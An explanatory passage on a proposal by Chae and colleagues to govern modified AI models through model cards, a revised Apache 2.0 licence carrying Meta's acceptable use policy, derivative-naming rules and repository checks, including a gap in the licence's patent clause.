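A model card is not legally binding by itself, so Chae and colleagues also drafted a revised version of Apache 2.0. Anyone who modified the model would have to say so in an accompanying model card and pass on the licence. The licence would include Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, which prohibits removing safeguards, and the developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously broke it.

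Anyone who modifies a model would also have to start the derivative's name with the original model's name. This would show the derivative's origin even when the uploader left the parent field blank. It would be awkward for merged models, because each parent's licence could require that parent's name to come first.

The draft's new section on acceptable use overrides sections 2, 4 and 9 of the licence, but not section 3, which grants the patent permission and describes it as irrevocable unless the user brings a patent suit. Someone who removed a model's safeguards could therefore argue that they had lost the right to copy the model but could still use the developer's patents. To enforce the policy through its patents, a developer would have to amend section 3 as well.

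The plan also relies on modifiers to report honestly on their own work. Chae and colleagues suggest that repositories could turn the card into a form, reward well-documented models with badges and better visibility, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. A repository could refuse any upload with an empty parentage section and compare the declared parent with the weights. These checks would catch careless modifiers and some dishonest ones, but those who wanted to avoid the form could publish elsewhere.
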